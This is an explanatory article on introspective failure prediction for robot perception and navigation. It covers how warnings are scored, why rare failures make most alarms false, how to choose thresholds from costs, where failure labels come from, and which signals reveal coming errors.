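# Introspective failure prediction in robot perception and navigation

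## What does it mean for a robot to predict its own failures, and how is a warning scored?

In introspective failure prediction, a second, learned model called a failure predictor runs alongside a robot's perception or navigation software and estimates the chance that this software is failing or about to fail. "Introspective" means only that the estimate concerns the robot's own software, and doesn't imply consciousness. Perception software turns sensor readings, most often camera images, into a description of the surroundings: how far away things are, what they are and where the robot itself is. Navigation software uses that description to pick a path. When the failure predictor's score crosses a threshold, the robot can slow down, stop, look again from another angle or hand control to a person. Research groups have built failure predictors for drones, ground robots and cars.

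Robots need to predict their own failures because vision software can fail without signaling an error. A program that estimates depth returns a depth map whether the image is sharp or ruined, and the next program uses the map the same way in both cases.

### From an overexposed image to a collision

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a small drone that flew through dense forest near Carnegie Mellon University at 1.5 metres per second, using a single forward-facing camera to find the trees. A ground station received the images and estimated depth by comparing each frame with earlier ones. The method works directly on pixel brightness, computing the camera movement for which the old frame, once re-projected, best matches the new one.

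Suppose the drone comes out of shade and low sun floods the lens, turning large patches of the image white. Every pixel inside a white patch looks the same, so many depths fit the images equally well, and the depth map may show a trunk too far away or leave it out. The planner takes the map as given and scores 78 candidate trajectories on progress towards the goal and risk of collision. Each trajectory is five metres long, which the drone flies in a little over three seconds. A trajectory that runs through the missing trunk scores well because the map shows free space there. The controller turns that trajectory into waypoints and follows them accurately. The drone replans as new images arrive, so one bad frame may do no harm, but if the glare lasts, the drone hits the tree. The planner and the controller both worked as designed, but neither received any information showing that the map was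 wrong.

The drone's wrong depth estimate for the trunk is a perception error, which is a wrong output from a perception module. The crash is a task failure, which means the robot fails at its job, for example by colliding with something, losing track of its position or needing a human to take over. Many perception errors don't cause a task failure. A wrong depth for a branch far off to the side does no harm if the drone flies straight on. Task failures can also happen without a perception error, as when a gust blows a drone with a perfect map into a tree. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, count perception errors among the significant sources of failure in autonomous robots, which is a weaker claim than treating the two as the same.

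Whoever trains a failure predictor therefore has to decide which of these it should predict. Daftry and colleagues chose something in between. They labelled each training image with the share of candidate trajectories that the perception system had correctly sorted into colliding and collision-free, using a stereo camera on the same drone to determine the correct answers. The trunk ahead affects this share far more than the branch off to the side does, though the share still doesn't record whether the drone crashed.

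Detecting a failure means reporting one that has already happened, and predicting it means warning beforehand. The same alarm can do both for different failures. An alarm on the washed-out frame detects a perception error, since the depth map is already wrong, and predicts a collision, since the tree is still some metres away. Published scores do not always separate detection from prediction. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports two figures for this reason, in a study of robots whose movements come from a neural network fed with camera images and a written instruction. An alarm at any time in a failed run counts as a detection, but only an alarm at or before the moment of failure counts as an early one. *PREFAIL* (2026), on robots that lift and place objects, is stricter and requires a warning before the last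 moment at which stopping would still help. A later warning counts as a false alarm even though the failure was real.

### Noise in the data and limits of the model

Rabiee and Biswas divide the causes of perception error into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, meaning the sensor reading does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Their examples are a depth estimator viewing a shadowed part of the scene and an object classifier distinguishing flowers that look alike. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model. A stereo algorithm finds depth by matching texture between two images, so a blank wall breaks its assumptions. A network that has learned to segment outdoor scenes, labeling every pixel with a category such as road, tree or sky, has no basis for segmenting a corridor.

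The overexposed frame is mostly a case of noise in the data. The camera never recorded the edge of the trunk, and no algorithm could recover it from that frame alone. A learned depth estimator trained only on well-exposed images would have both problems, because the frame would also be unlike its training data.

More training data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but neither can restore what the sensor failed to record, so a robot has to plan around that missing information. Novelty detectors, a popular safeguard, flag out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. But a forest path in deep shadow may be entirely familiar and still unreadable, and Rabiee and Biswas point out that novelty detection doesn't help in such cases.

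They also model the output of a perception system at time t as x̂ = x ⊕ δ, where x is the true state of the world, δ is the error, and ⊕ combines the two. The error is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the sensor reading and any earlier estimates the system used. They define introspective perception as learning this whole distribution from data. Most earlier failure predictors learn only how likely the output is to be bad enough to count as a failure. That may be enough for an alarm, but a robot that fuses several sensors benefits from the full distribution because it can then weight each measurement properly.

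### Where the idea came from

The idea entered robotics through mine mapping. Baker, Morris, Ferguson and colleagues (2004), in *A Campaign in Autonomous Mine Mapping*, report eight deployments of a robot into the abandoned Mathies coal mine near Pittsburgh. The robot worked without communications and with little chance of rescue, so it needed a dependable way to recover from failures by itself. Aaron Morris addressed this need in his 2007 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*. He calls the problem "operational uncertainty", meaning ambiguity in the robot's estimate of its own state while it carries out a task, and traces it to unexpected disturbances, failing hardware and software built on false assumptions. His framework monitors the robot's computational state and tracks its operating mode, much as a navigation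 system tracks position. Morris claims it was the first of its kind on a field robot, and Daftry and colleagues credit him with introducing the concept to robotics.

A group at Oxford narrowed the question to perception, specifically to classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "traffic light" to an image. In *Knowing When We Don't Know*, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues (2013) argued that a classifier should give confident probabilities when it is right and less confident ones when it is wrong, and that the usual accuracy figures do not measure this. They trained five classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. All five were almost perfect on held-out images, with precision of 1.000 and recall between 0.965 and 0.995 (both terms are defined below). They then tested the classifiers on five kinds of sign absent from training, for which both available labels were wrong.

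The Oxford group measured a classifier's uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 0 when the classifier puts all its probability on one label and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly. LogitBoost, a method that combines many simple decision rules, averaged between 0.007 and 0.021 on the unseen signs. A value of 0.021 corresponds to a probability of about 99.8% for a wrong label. The best Gaussian process classifier averaged between 0.259 and 0.804. The group attributed the difference to how the methods use their training data. LogitBoost learns one boundary between the two classes, whereas a Gaussian process averages over all the boundaries that fit the data, and those boundaries diverge far from the data. The averaging also made the Gaussian process less confident about many images that it labelled correctly.

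The longer follow-up, *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, 2015), added pedestrians and cars. In it, a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, had suitably low confidence in its mistakes but also in nearly everything else. Low confidence in mistakes therefore can't be the only standard, because a classifier that always had low confidence would meet it. *Driven Learning for Driving* (Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, 2013) used the classifier's uncertainty for a different purpose, to choose which images a person should label next.

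All of this work predicts failure from the classifier's output, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, used the input image. They ran a vision system on a set of images, recorded how well it did on each, and trained a separate model, ALERT, to predict that result from general image features such as colour, texture and edge patterns. Once trained, ALERT needs only the image, so it can reject a frame before the vision system processes it. The same method works for any vision system. On pictures from a ground robot, ALERT flagged frames with strong shadows, overexposure or underexposure.

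Zhang and colleagues argue that a second model can be useful for predicting failures even when its knowledge can't easily be built into the first model to prevent them, because knowing that an answer is wrong seldom reveals the right one. An image segmentation, for example, can be wrong in an enormous number of ways. Many vision systems also involve no learning or use only small patches of an image, so facts about the whole image, such as its exposure, are hard to add. The argument is weakest for yes-or-no questions, where knowing that an answer is wrong does reveal the right one. For those, Zhang and colleagues claim only that ALERT finds images on which the answer is unreliable, such as a greyscale photograph when the question is whether something is red.

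### Measures of a warning

To score a predictor, an evaluator cuts recordings into short windows (or takes whole runs) and notes for each whether a warning came and whether a failure followed. Write TP for true warnings, FP for false alarms, FN for missed failures, and TN for the quiet remainder. Then:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of failures that had a warning;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of warnings that a failure followed;
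- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of uneventful windows with a warning in them.

False alarms affect both precision and the false-alarm rate, but precision is calculated over all warnings and the false-alarm rate over all cases without a failure. When failures are rare, a predictor can therefore have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so many papers also report the AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate over all thresholds. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor.

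*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor on a physical robot that caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its recall was therefore 73%, its false-alarm rate 13% and its precision 89%. The AUROC was 0.84, but with only 19 attempts, the 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00, which is consistent with anything from a mediocre monitor to a perfect one.

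The same monitor raised its alarms a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it predicts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, defines the alarm time as the first moment the score reaches the threshold, and averages it over failed runs. That average means little without the failure times, because an alarm eight seconds into a run is early if the failure comes at fifteen seconds but useless if it comes at seven. The lead time needed also depends on the response, since an automatic brake needs far less than a person who has to take over.

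Researchers also disagree on whether earlier alarms are better. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) scores a correct alarm at time t in a run of length T as 1 − t/T, so earlier alarms always score higher. PREFAIL divides the time of the alarm by the deadline for useful action and treats 1.0 as ideal, because stopping early throws away work that the robot could still have done. In a run of 100 steps with a deadline at step 60, an alarm at step 30 scores 0.70 on the first measure and 0.50 on the second. An alarm at step 55 scores 0.45 and 0.92, so the two measures rank the alarms in opposite order. Preferring early alarms looks safer for a vehicle near people, but only if they are as reliable as late ones.

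Navigation researchers often also evaluate the whole robot by distance per intervention, the average distance it covers between moments when a human takes control to prevent a failure. Daftry and colleagues counted an intervention whenever the pilot had to override the drone to prevent a crash. The measure reflects what an operator cares about, and it includes how well the robot responds to a warning. But false alarms barely affect it, so a drone that dodged sideways every few metres for no reason could still have an excellent distance per intervention. It also depends on the pilot's judgement that a crash was coming.

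The last common measure suits robots that can decline to act on an image. The evaluator sorts the test images by predicted reliability, discards the least reliable share, and computes the perception system's error on the rest, repeating this for every share from none to nearly all. Suppose a system gets 20 images in 100 wrong. If it declines 20 images at random, its error on the remaining 80 stays at about 20%. If a predictor chooses which 20 to decline, and 12 of those are images the system gets wrong, 8 errors remain in 80 images, or 10%. A perfect predictor would bring the error to zero. When plotting these results, Zhang and colleagues, and later Daftry and colleagues, define the rate on the horizontal axis as the share of images declined, but the procedure they describe plots the share kept.

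### Why most warnings of a rare failure are false

Precision depends on how often failures occur, and failures are rare in navigation. In a hypothetical drive of 10,000 one-second windows, a little under three hours, 10 windows precede a failure. The predictor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | about 500 |
| No warning | 1 | about 9,490 |

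Of about 509 warnings, 9 (1.8%) are correct. The robot gets a false alarm every twenty seconds on average. For half the warnings to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

In real data, neighbouring windows look alike, so 500 windows with false alarms might amount to fifty periods of needless caution, and the ten windows before a failure might all belong to two crashes. Counting by episode makes the figures less extreme, but false alarms still far outnumber crashes.

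Plain accuracy hides the problem. A predictor that never warns is right in 99.9% of these windows, while the one in the table is right in 95%. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of uneventful windows without a warning, ranks the table's predictor higher, at 92.5% against 50%, but it doesn't show that 98 in 100 of its warnings are false. The stove monitor's 89% precision is high largely because 11 of its 19 attempts failed. With the same recall and false-alarm rate but one failure in a hundred attempts, its precision would be between 5 and 6%.

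### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A predictor that is wrong 98 times in 100 can still be worth having if a false alarm costs a second of slow driving and a missed failure costs the robot. Let p be the probability that a failure follows, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Silence costs p × M on average, and a warning costs (1 − p) × F, if one assumes that the warning averts the failure at no further cost. Warning is the cheaper choice whenever

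p > F / (F + M).

When a missed failure and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. When a missed failure is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.25, so the robot carries on over a smaller range of probabilities. Grimmett and colleagues work through both cases in a 2015 paper, for a car that must choose between stopping and going. They also note that in automatic emergency braking a needless emergency stop is the worse outcome, so the threshold there belongs above 0.5.

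Grimmett and colleagues advise engineers to decide how bad each kind of error is and derive the threshold from that, arguing that severity is usually easier to estimate than a probability threshold. This is reasonable for a delay or a dented bumper, but harder to accept for an injured pedestrian. It is still useful to check a threshold by working out how bad it implies each error is. Daftry and colleagues used 0.5 in all their flights. If their score were the probability of a crash, that threshold would treat a crash as no worse than a needless three-second manoeuvre. But their model learned from the share of trajectories judged correctly, so its score was not a crash probability, and 0.5 is better read as a workable setting than as a decision about how bad a crash is.

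Zhang and colleagues gave a system one point for a right answer, minus half a point for a wrong one, and zero for declining to answer. Under this scoring, the system should answer unless its chance of being wrong exceeds two in three, which is a lenient threshold for a moving machine. They then varied the penalty for wrong answers to see when ALERT still helped. In the best of six applications, ALERT raised the total score for any penalty between 0.14 and 9 points, but in the worst it did so only between 0.41 and 0.67. When the penalty is below an application's range, the system scores highest by always answering, and when it is above the range, by always declining.

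The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a classifier assigns 0.1% to a pedestrian who is plainly there, the car drives on unless the penalty for missing a pedestrian is at least about 1,000 times the penalty for a needless stop. Setting the penalty that high makes the car stop for this pedestrian, but also for every empty stretch of road that scores above 0.1%, and the car would still not stop for the next pedestrian, to whom the classifier may assign one in a million. The Oxford group stresses that adjusting the penalties cannot make up for misleading probabilities. They tested penalties for a missed object that ranged from equal to the false-alarm penalty to 10 million times as large. At the top of that range the threshold is about one in ten million. Their largest test set held 24,000 images, too few to check whether a probability that small is correct, so at extreme penalties the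 rule depends on the least tested part of the predictor.

In the example of the 10,000 windows, the 9 true warnings outweigh the 500 false ones if a missed failure is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. A collision is easily that much worse than a moment of slow driving, but perhaps not than an emergency stop in fast traffic. This assumes that the robot's response always works. If the response averts only half of the failures it is meant to prevent, the break-even ratio doubles to about 111. *RESCUE* (2026) tested whether interventions work by comparing what happened with and without them from simulated and restored robot states, over 1,562 episodes and 128,340 alternative continuations. Some monitors with the best scores for detection and timing did net harm once the evaluation included false alarms, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening.

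## Where do the examples of failure come from?

A failure predictor learns from recorded sensor readings, each labeled with whether the robot's software failed on it. Readings are easy to collect, since a camera produces dozens a second. Labels are much harder to get, because failures are rare, expensive to provoke and specific to one piece of software.

Failures stay rare even when researchers try to cause them, and on a real robot every collision would also mean a repair. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a simulated wheeled robot crossing a 20-metre-square arena among eight round obstacles. Half the runs contained a deliberate fault, such as a drifting controller or a sensor that dropped out at random. Even so, 95.05% of the timesteps were normal, about 2% were near-misses and none was a collision.

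One robot's labels can't simply be reused for another, because an image that causes errors in one stereo program may cause none in a different one. People could label each program's mistakes by hand, but Rabiee and Biswas point out that this is laborious and that the resulting predictor is accurate only in places where someone did the labelling. In their 2023 theory, they try to get the labels from data that the robot records anyway.

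### Measuring errors without knowing the truth

The theory treats a perception module as a function F that takes sensor readings z and, in many systems, earlier estimates y, and returns an estimate x̂ = F(z, y). A pedestrian tracker, for example, takes the current camera image, the boxes another program has drawn around people, and the positions it estimated a moment ago. The module's error δ has a distribution φ(z, y) that depends on these inputs.

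An introspection function receives the same z and y and returns an estimate of φ. Rabiee and Biswas write it as I(F)[z, y], which makes clear that it is specific to one F. They train it by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the predicted errors and a set of recorded errors.

Recording an error requires the true state x, which the robot doesn't have. Rabiee and Biswas instead use an estimate that is probably better than x̂, taken from another sensor or from the robot's own later data.

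The other sensor is a supervisory sensor, meaning a more reliable one that the robot carries mainly during training. If x̂′ is the estimate from that sensor, then

error at time t ≈ x̂(t) ⊖ x̂′(t),

where ⊖ is ordinary subtraction when the estimates are distances. Suppose a stereo program puts the nearest surface 4 m away and a depth camera puts it at 2 m. The error is 4 − 2 = +2 m. The stereo program has reported two metres of free space that don't exist, so it has missed an obstacle. With the readings reversed, the error would be −2 m and the stereo program would have reported a phantom obstacle.

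Small differences don't matter much, so Rabiee and Biswas set a tolerance. In one test, they counted a depth estimate as failed when it was off by more than 1 m. Their introspection function for depth therefore has to learn only the probabilities that the estimate is much too near, about right or much too far. They chose these three categories because they are easier to learn than a full probability curve and still useful for predicting collisions.

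Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, since the others can run a copy of the trained predictor. The supervisor can also be software that is too slow to run on a moving robot. For example, a program that reconstructs a scene from hundreds of images can process the day's recordings overnight and produce reference depths to compare with those from the robot's faster program.

A robot without a better sensor can compare its estimates over time. Let x̃(t − d) be its estimate of the state d seconds ago, revised with everything it has recorded since, and let H be the calculation that carries this state forward to the present. Then

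error at time t ≈ x̂(t) ⊖ H(x̃(t − d)).

Suppose a robot first estimates that a post is 6 m away. It drives 1 m towards the post and uses the extra views to revise the original distance to 5 m, so the post should now be 4 m away. If the estimate from the newest image is 4.6 m, the label for that image is an error of +0.6 m.

This method assumes that hindsight improves an estimate, which is reasonable when the errors vary from image to image. An error that recurs from every viewpoint would remain after the revision, so the label would be close to zero. The method also depends on knowing how far the robot moved. Rabiee and Biswas used it for visual SLAM, in which a robot builds a map from camera images while tracking its own position, and checked the camera's estimated motion against a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They claim that comparison over time removes the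 need for a high-fidelity sensor, but that experiment still relied on one.

Both methods produce many more labels than crashes would. A depth estimate that is wrong by 2 m counts as an example even if the robot was turning away at the time. Rabiee and Biswas argue that such small errors are frequent and sometimes accumulate into catastrophic failures, and that a predictor can therefore learn to prevent catastrophes without seeing many. The argument doesn't apply to failures that begin outside perception.

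### iVOA: a stereo camera checked by a depth camera

The depth version of the idea came first, in *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019), which tested an obstacle avoidance system on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot. The robot carried a pair of ordinary cameras and a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light. Its main obstacle detector, JPP-C, picks points in space and checks whether the two cameras' images match there, which would indicate an object.

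Rabiee and Biswas say their labels come from differences between the plans that the two sensors would produce, but their algorithm compares the sensors one point at a time. It lays a grid of points on the ground ahead of the robot and checks for obstacles within 10 cm of each point, once with the stereo cameras and once with the Kinect. It then cuts out the patch of 100 × 100 pixels around each point in the left camera's image and gives the patch one of four labels.

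| Stereo result | Kinect result | Label for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Correctly found no obstacle |
| Free | Blocked | Missed obstacle |
| Blocked | Free | Phantom obstacle |
| Blocked | Blocked | Correctly found an obstacle |

Separating the two kinds of mistake helps a planner because a missed obstacle can cause a collision, while a phantom one usually causes only a detour or a needless stop. The patches also show where in the image the mistake is, whereas the drone predictor of Daftry and colleagues gave one score for the whole frame.

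A convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, learned to predict the label from the patch alone. After training, the system no longer uses the Kinect. It passes each patch through the network 20 times, each time switching off a random half of the units in two layers. If the 20 predictions vary widely, the system treats its prediction as uncertain and can withhold it.

To collect the data, a person drove the robot by joystick for more than 1.4 km, through several buildings and outdoors over wet and dry asphalt, concrete and tile. This produced about 120,000 frames and 6 million labelled patches. The frames are less varied than their number suggests, because they were taken about 1.2 cm apart on average and neighbouring ones are almost identical. Rabiee and Biswas assigned whole drives to either training or testing, which keeps near-copies of training images out of the test set.

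Accuracy, averaged over the four classes, was about 90% on all the test patches. Discarding the 30% of patches on which the network was least certain raised it above 96%. The discarded patches came about equally from all four classes, so the gain didn't come from dropping the hard classes. But a robot using this filter has no prediction for the discarded patches, and it still has to drive past whatever they show. The average also gives rare mistakes the same weight as common successes, so most warnings could still be false if mistakes are rare.

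Rabiee and Biswas also grouped the failures that the network predicted most confidently. One group contained reflections and glare, and the other contained the dark strips at the bottom of walls. The network had not been given information about either cause. An engineer could use such groups to decide what to fix first, although the researchers chose the number of groups after looking at a plot of the data.

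The researchers then replaced JPP-C with ELAS, which estimates depth for every pixel, and trained a new predictor. In an example scene, both programs mistook a reflection on a tiled floor for a hole, but only JPP-C missed a blank wall. Each predictor correctly predicted how its own program would behave. The 2019 experiments tested only prediction, and the researchers left connecting the warnings to the robot's planner for later work.

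### People who take over

Human supervisors also supply labels when they take control from a robot, because each takeover marks a situation that somebody thought was bad. Self-driving developers call these takeovers disengagements and already count them to measure progress. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) proposed training on them directly, and researchers have since trained failure predictors on takeovers of BMW test cars.

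Kahn and colleagues also used a Jackal, but on pavements. A person walked behind it with a remote control and took over when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. Over six hours and 17.4 km, the person disengaged the robot 1,926 times, or once every nine metres. A mature system would fail far less often, but these disengagements still made up only about 5.5% of the 34,800 recorded data points. The researchers therefore filled half of every training batch with sequences that ended in a disengagement.

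The network takes a camera image and a series of possible steering commands, and predicts the probability of a disengagement (a person taking over) after each command. The robot compares many such series, chooses the one with the lowest total predicted probability and executes its first command, then repeats the process with a new image. The failure predictor therefore steers the robot instead of raising a separate alarm. It needs no definition of the task, because the disengagements show what the person wanted the robot to avoid.

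On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 m between disengagements, compared with 13.4 m for a network that imitated recorded steering and 2.0 m for an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Kahn and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the competing methods perfectly. In a separate test, they drove the robot 1.3 km, trained the network further on that data and repeated the drive. The average rose from 101.2 m to 218.3 m, which corresponds to a drop from roughly 13 disengagements to 6. Because the network had already seen the route, this is weak evidence of improvement elsewhere.

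A takeover records a person's judgement, and people differ in when they choose to intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened early, whereas intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met obstacles. Two people watching the same drive could therefore give the same image opposite labels, although the type of situation explained more of the variation in timing than expertise did. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising simulated robots tended to step in when progress stalled, so some takeovers may reflect impatience more than danger.

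People also react late. For robots that handle objects, *ValueFormer* (2026) starts each failure label 1.5 seconds before the person takes over and excludes the preceding 3.5 seconds as ambiguous. Without such a correction, a predictor would learn that the images just before the takeover were fine, when a warning would be most useful. But a fixed 1.5 seconds can't be right for every operator and every mistake.

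After a takeover, nobody can see whether the robot would have failed without it. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) solved a similar problem in drone tests by repeating each flight the predictor had stopped, this time without the predictor, to see whether the drone would crash. Repeating a trial this way would be too dangerous with a car and a pedestrian. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends at least logging what triggered each takeover and which motion the robot had proposed, so that protective stops can be distinguished from help with a task.

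*Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) notes that a person supervising the robot must stay vigilant throughout and may find this exhausting. Kahn and colleagues call constant supervision tedious and costly, and suggest that the robot should learn when to ask for a supervisor, which would itself require a failure predictor.

### Failures in simulation

Researchers can collect failures in simulation, where crashes damage nothing and the true distance to every surface is known. These failures can also come from the exact system that needs a predictor. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) uses this approach for a robot that navigates inside blood vessels, because nobody would deliberately cause failures in a patient. The researchers first trained the navigation policy and ran it in simulation. They then trained a predictor on the successful and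 failed runs to estimate the chance of failure within the next 20 control steps. Simulation also allows many more trials than hardware. The 2022 drone study estimated error rates in 20,000 simulated environments but ran 15 hardware trials in each of two settings.

Simulated failures are useful if they resemble real ones. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) grouped the collisions of a camera-guided robot in a simulated office and found that the causes included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged gaps. Several of these groups matched causes that people had earlier identified by hand. *RADIUM* (2024) searched a simulator for situations in which a vision-based driving policy would fail, then recreated them with a real vehicle, where the predicted failures also occurred.

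Recognising a real failure from its appearance is harder. *I-FailSense* (2025) trained a failure detector for robot arms on simulated runs and tested it on real ones, where its recall dropped sharply even though its precision and overall accuracy rose. It did best when the researchers trained its final detection layers only on real failures and kept the image representation learned earlier. This result is compatible with the one from *RADIUM*, because a situation that causes a crash in simulation can also cause one in reality while looking quite different to a camera. The policy in *RADIUM* also steered by depth images, which probably change less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Simulation therefore seems a good way to find out where a robot will fail, but a predictor that uses colour images is likely to need some real failures too.

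### When the supervisor makes the same mistake

Labels from a supervisory sensor are only as good as that sensor. The Kinect fails in strong sunlight because the light interferes with its infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect training data only indoors, or outdoors when there was little sun. Their data therefore had no examples of direct sunlight ruining an ordinary camera's image. They regard 3D lidar as the ideal supervisory sensor but used the Kinect because it was cheap.

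Shiny floors are another problem. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) tested a first-generation Kinect on them and found large gaps in its depth readings, while a stereo camera returned completely wrong depths. A single-beam lidar was unaffected. Where the supervisor returns no reading, it can't reveal the stereo camera's mistake, so the predictor loses examples of one of the failures it most needs to learn. Some examples remain, since iVOA correctly predicted that reflections in a puddle would produce phantom obstacles.

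Glass can mislead lidar as well. *GlassGuard* (2026) explains that laser pulses may pass through a pane and leave it off the robot's map, and *Robust Fusion of LiDAR and Wide-Angle Camera Data for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2017) reports that both its lidar and its camera registered the objects behind the glass. Suppose a glass door stands 2 m ahead with a wall 2 m behind it. Both sensors measure 4 m, the difference is zero, and the label is "correctly found no obstacle". Training on that label teaches the predictor to be confident in front of glass doors, which is worse than having no label. Comparing estimates over time wouldn't help if the robot saw through the pane from every angle.

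The supervisor can also be wrong when the camera is right. According to *3DRef* (2024), reflections from glass and mirrors create phantom walls in lidar maps. If the camera correctly shows open floor there, the comparison wrongly records a missed obstacle, and the predictor learns to raise false alarms.

A person walking behind the robot would usually notice the glass door and take over. Takeovers can therefore label failures that two sensors both miss, while labels from comparing sensors aren't affected by the person's caution or slow reactions. Using both would make sense, and a takeover where the sensors agreed would be a reason to check the supervisor.

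### After an update to the perception software

An introspection function describes the errors of one perception function, so any change to that function can make it outdated. If an update fixes a stereo program's errors on blank walls but introduces errors on foliage, the old predictor will still flag the walls and may miss the new errors. Rabiee and Biswas accept that the predictor needs retraining after an update. They expect small updates to leave the pattern of errors mostly unchanged, so that adjusting the existing predictor would be enough and would take less computation than starting again. They call this a reasonable assumption and don't test it. The comparison of JPP-C with ELAS shows how much errors can differ between two programs, but a small update is a milder change than switching programs.

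The work needed for retraining depends on where the labels came from. If they came from a supervisory sensor, engineers can get new labels without another drive by running the updated software on stored images and comparing its output with the stored depth readings. Simulated runs are also easy to repeat. Takeovers are harder to reuse, because the updated robot would have steered differently and reached different places. Kahn and colleagues say that the best data come from the policy in use, since its disengagements reflect how it fails. A predictor trained on takeovers therefore needs new supervised driving after a substantial update, and a person has to follow a better robot for longer to collect the same number of failures.

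## Which signals reveal a coming failure, and how do they compare?

A failure predictor needs an input signal as well as labels that mark past failures. Researchers have tried four kinds of signal: the raw sensor input, the activations inside the perception network, the spread of outputs from several versions of that network, and contradictions between sensors, frames or programs.

The overexposed frame from the forest flight would probably show up in all four signals. The white patches are visible in the image, and they would make a depth network's activations differ from those on a normal frame. Several networks would predict different depths for the missing trunk, and a lidar would measure a surface where the camera-based estimate showed free space. Other failures appear in only one or two of these signals, so the choice of signal determines which failures the predictor can catch.

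### The raw sensor input

ALERT, the forest drone's predictor and iVOA all predict failures from the camera image. Rabiee and Biswas did the same for ORB-SLAM, a popular visual SLAM program. ORB-SLAM finds small distinctive points, called features, in each image, matches them in later images, and calculates the camera's motion from how they shift. The edge of the robot's own shadow is a misleading feature because it is sharp and easy to match but moves with the robot, so ORB-SLAM can underestimate how far the robot moved.

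Rabiee and Biswas's predictor takes one image and returns a map of the same size, in which each pixel's value, between 0 and 1, is the expected matching error there. The training data include matching errors only at scattered features, so Rabiee and Biswas fill the gaps with a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each filled-in value, and exclude pixels with high uncertainty from training. The predictor learned to expect large errors on the robot's shadow, surface reflections, lens flare and pedestrians without being given a list of these causes. A hand-written check that measures how much detail an image contains can find blank or blurred images, but it would rate the crisp corners of a shadow as good features.

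Like ALERT, a predictor of this kind works with any perception program and requires only one pass through a fairly small network, but it receives no information about what the perception program is doing. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, 2020) lists faults that General Motors encountered while developing perception software, including data that go missing inside the network, processing delays, and a frozen input, where the detector receives the previous frame again. If the detector's feed freezes, a predictor connected directly to the camera still receives a sharp, well-lit, current image, and nothing in that image would trigger an alarm.

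When the perception program is itself a neural network, whatever causes an error in it might also cause one in the predictor, since both take the same image as input. Rabiee and Biswas argue that the predictor has an easier task. A dark image may not contain enough information to estimate depth, but recognising that it is too dark takes much less information. This argument is convincing for noise in the data, the case they have in mind, but less so for an ordinary-looking image that the perception network gets wrong because of a gap in its training.

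### The network's internal activations

An object detector such as Faster R-CNN draws a labelled box around each car or person it finds. It first passes the image through a stack of layers called the backbone. Each layer produces many grids of numbers, called channels, and each number (an activation) measures how strongly a learned pattern is present at one position in the image.

In *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (2021), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub used these internal features to predict when a detector's accuracy on a frame would fall below a critical level. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues reimplemented the method, which computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the last backbone layer. In ResNet-50, a common backbone,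 that layer has 2,048 channels, so each image yields 6,144 numbers. A small network uses these numbers to classify the image as "error" or "no error". For training, a frame is labelled "error" when its mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1 averaged over object types, is below 0.5.

Yatbaz and colleagues' own method keeps the layout of the grids. It sets the weakest 70% to 90% of the activations to zero, on the theory that they mostly interfere with the prediction, and passes the rest to a second image network. They trained the detector on 60% of the images and the failure predictor on another 20%, then tested both on the remaining 20%. The separation matters because a detector makes fewer mistakes on its own training images, so a predictor trained on them would have too few errors to learn from.

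One study compared five methods on two collections of driving images, KITTI from Karlsruhe and BDD from the United States, with two detectors. The four methods that read activations had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.84. The fifth combined hand-made image features, such as the number of corners and the variety of colours, with the detector's confidence scores and box counts, and scored only 0.57 to 0.67. This is evidence that activations predict failures better than hand-made features do. It doesn't show that they are better than the raw image, because the study didn't test a network that learned from the image directly.

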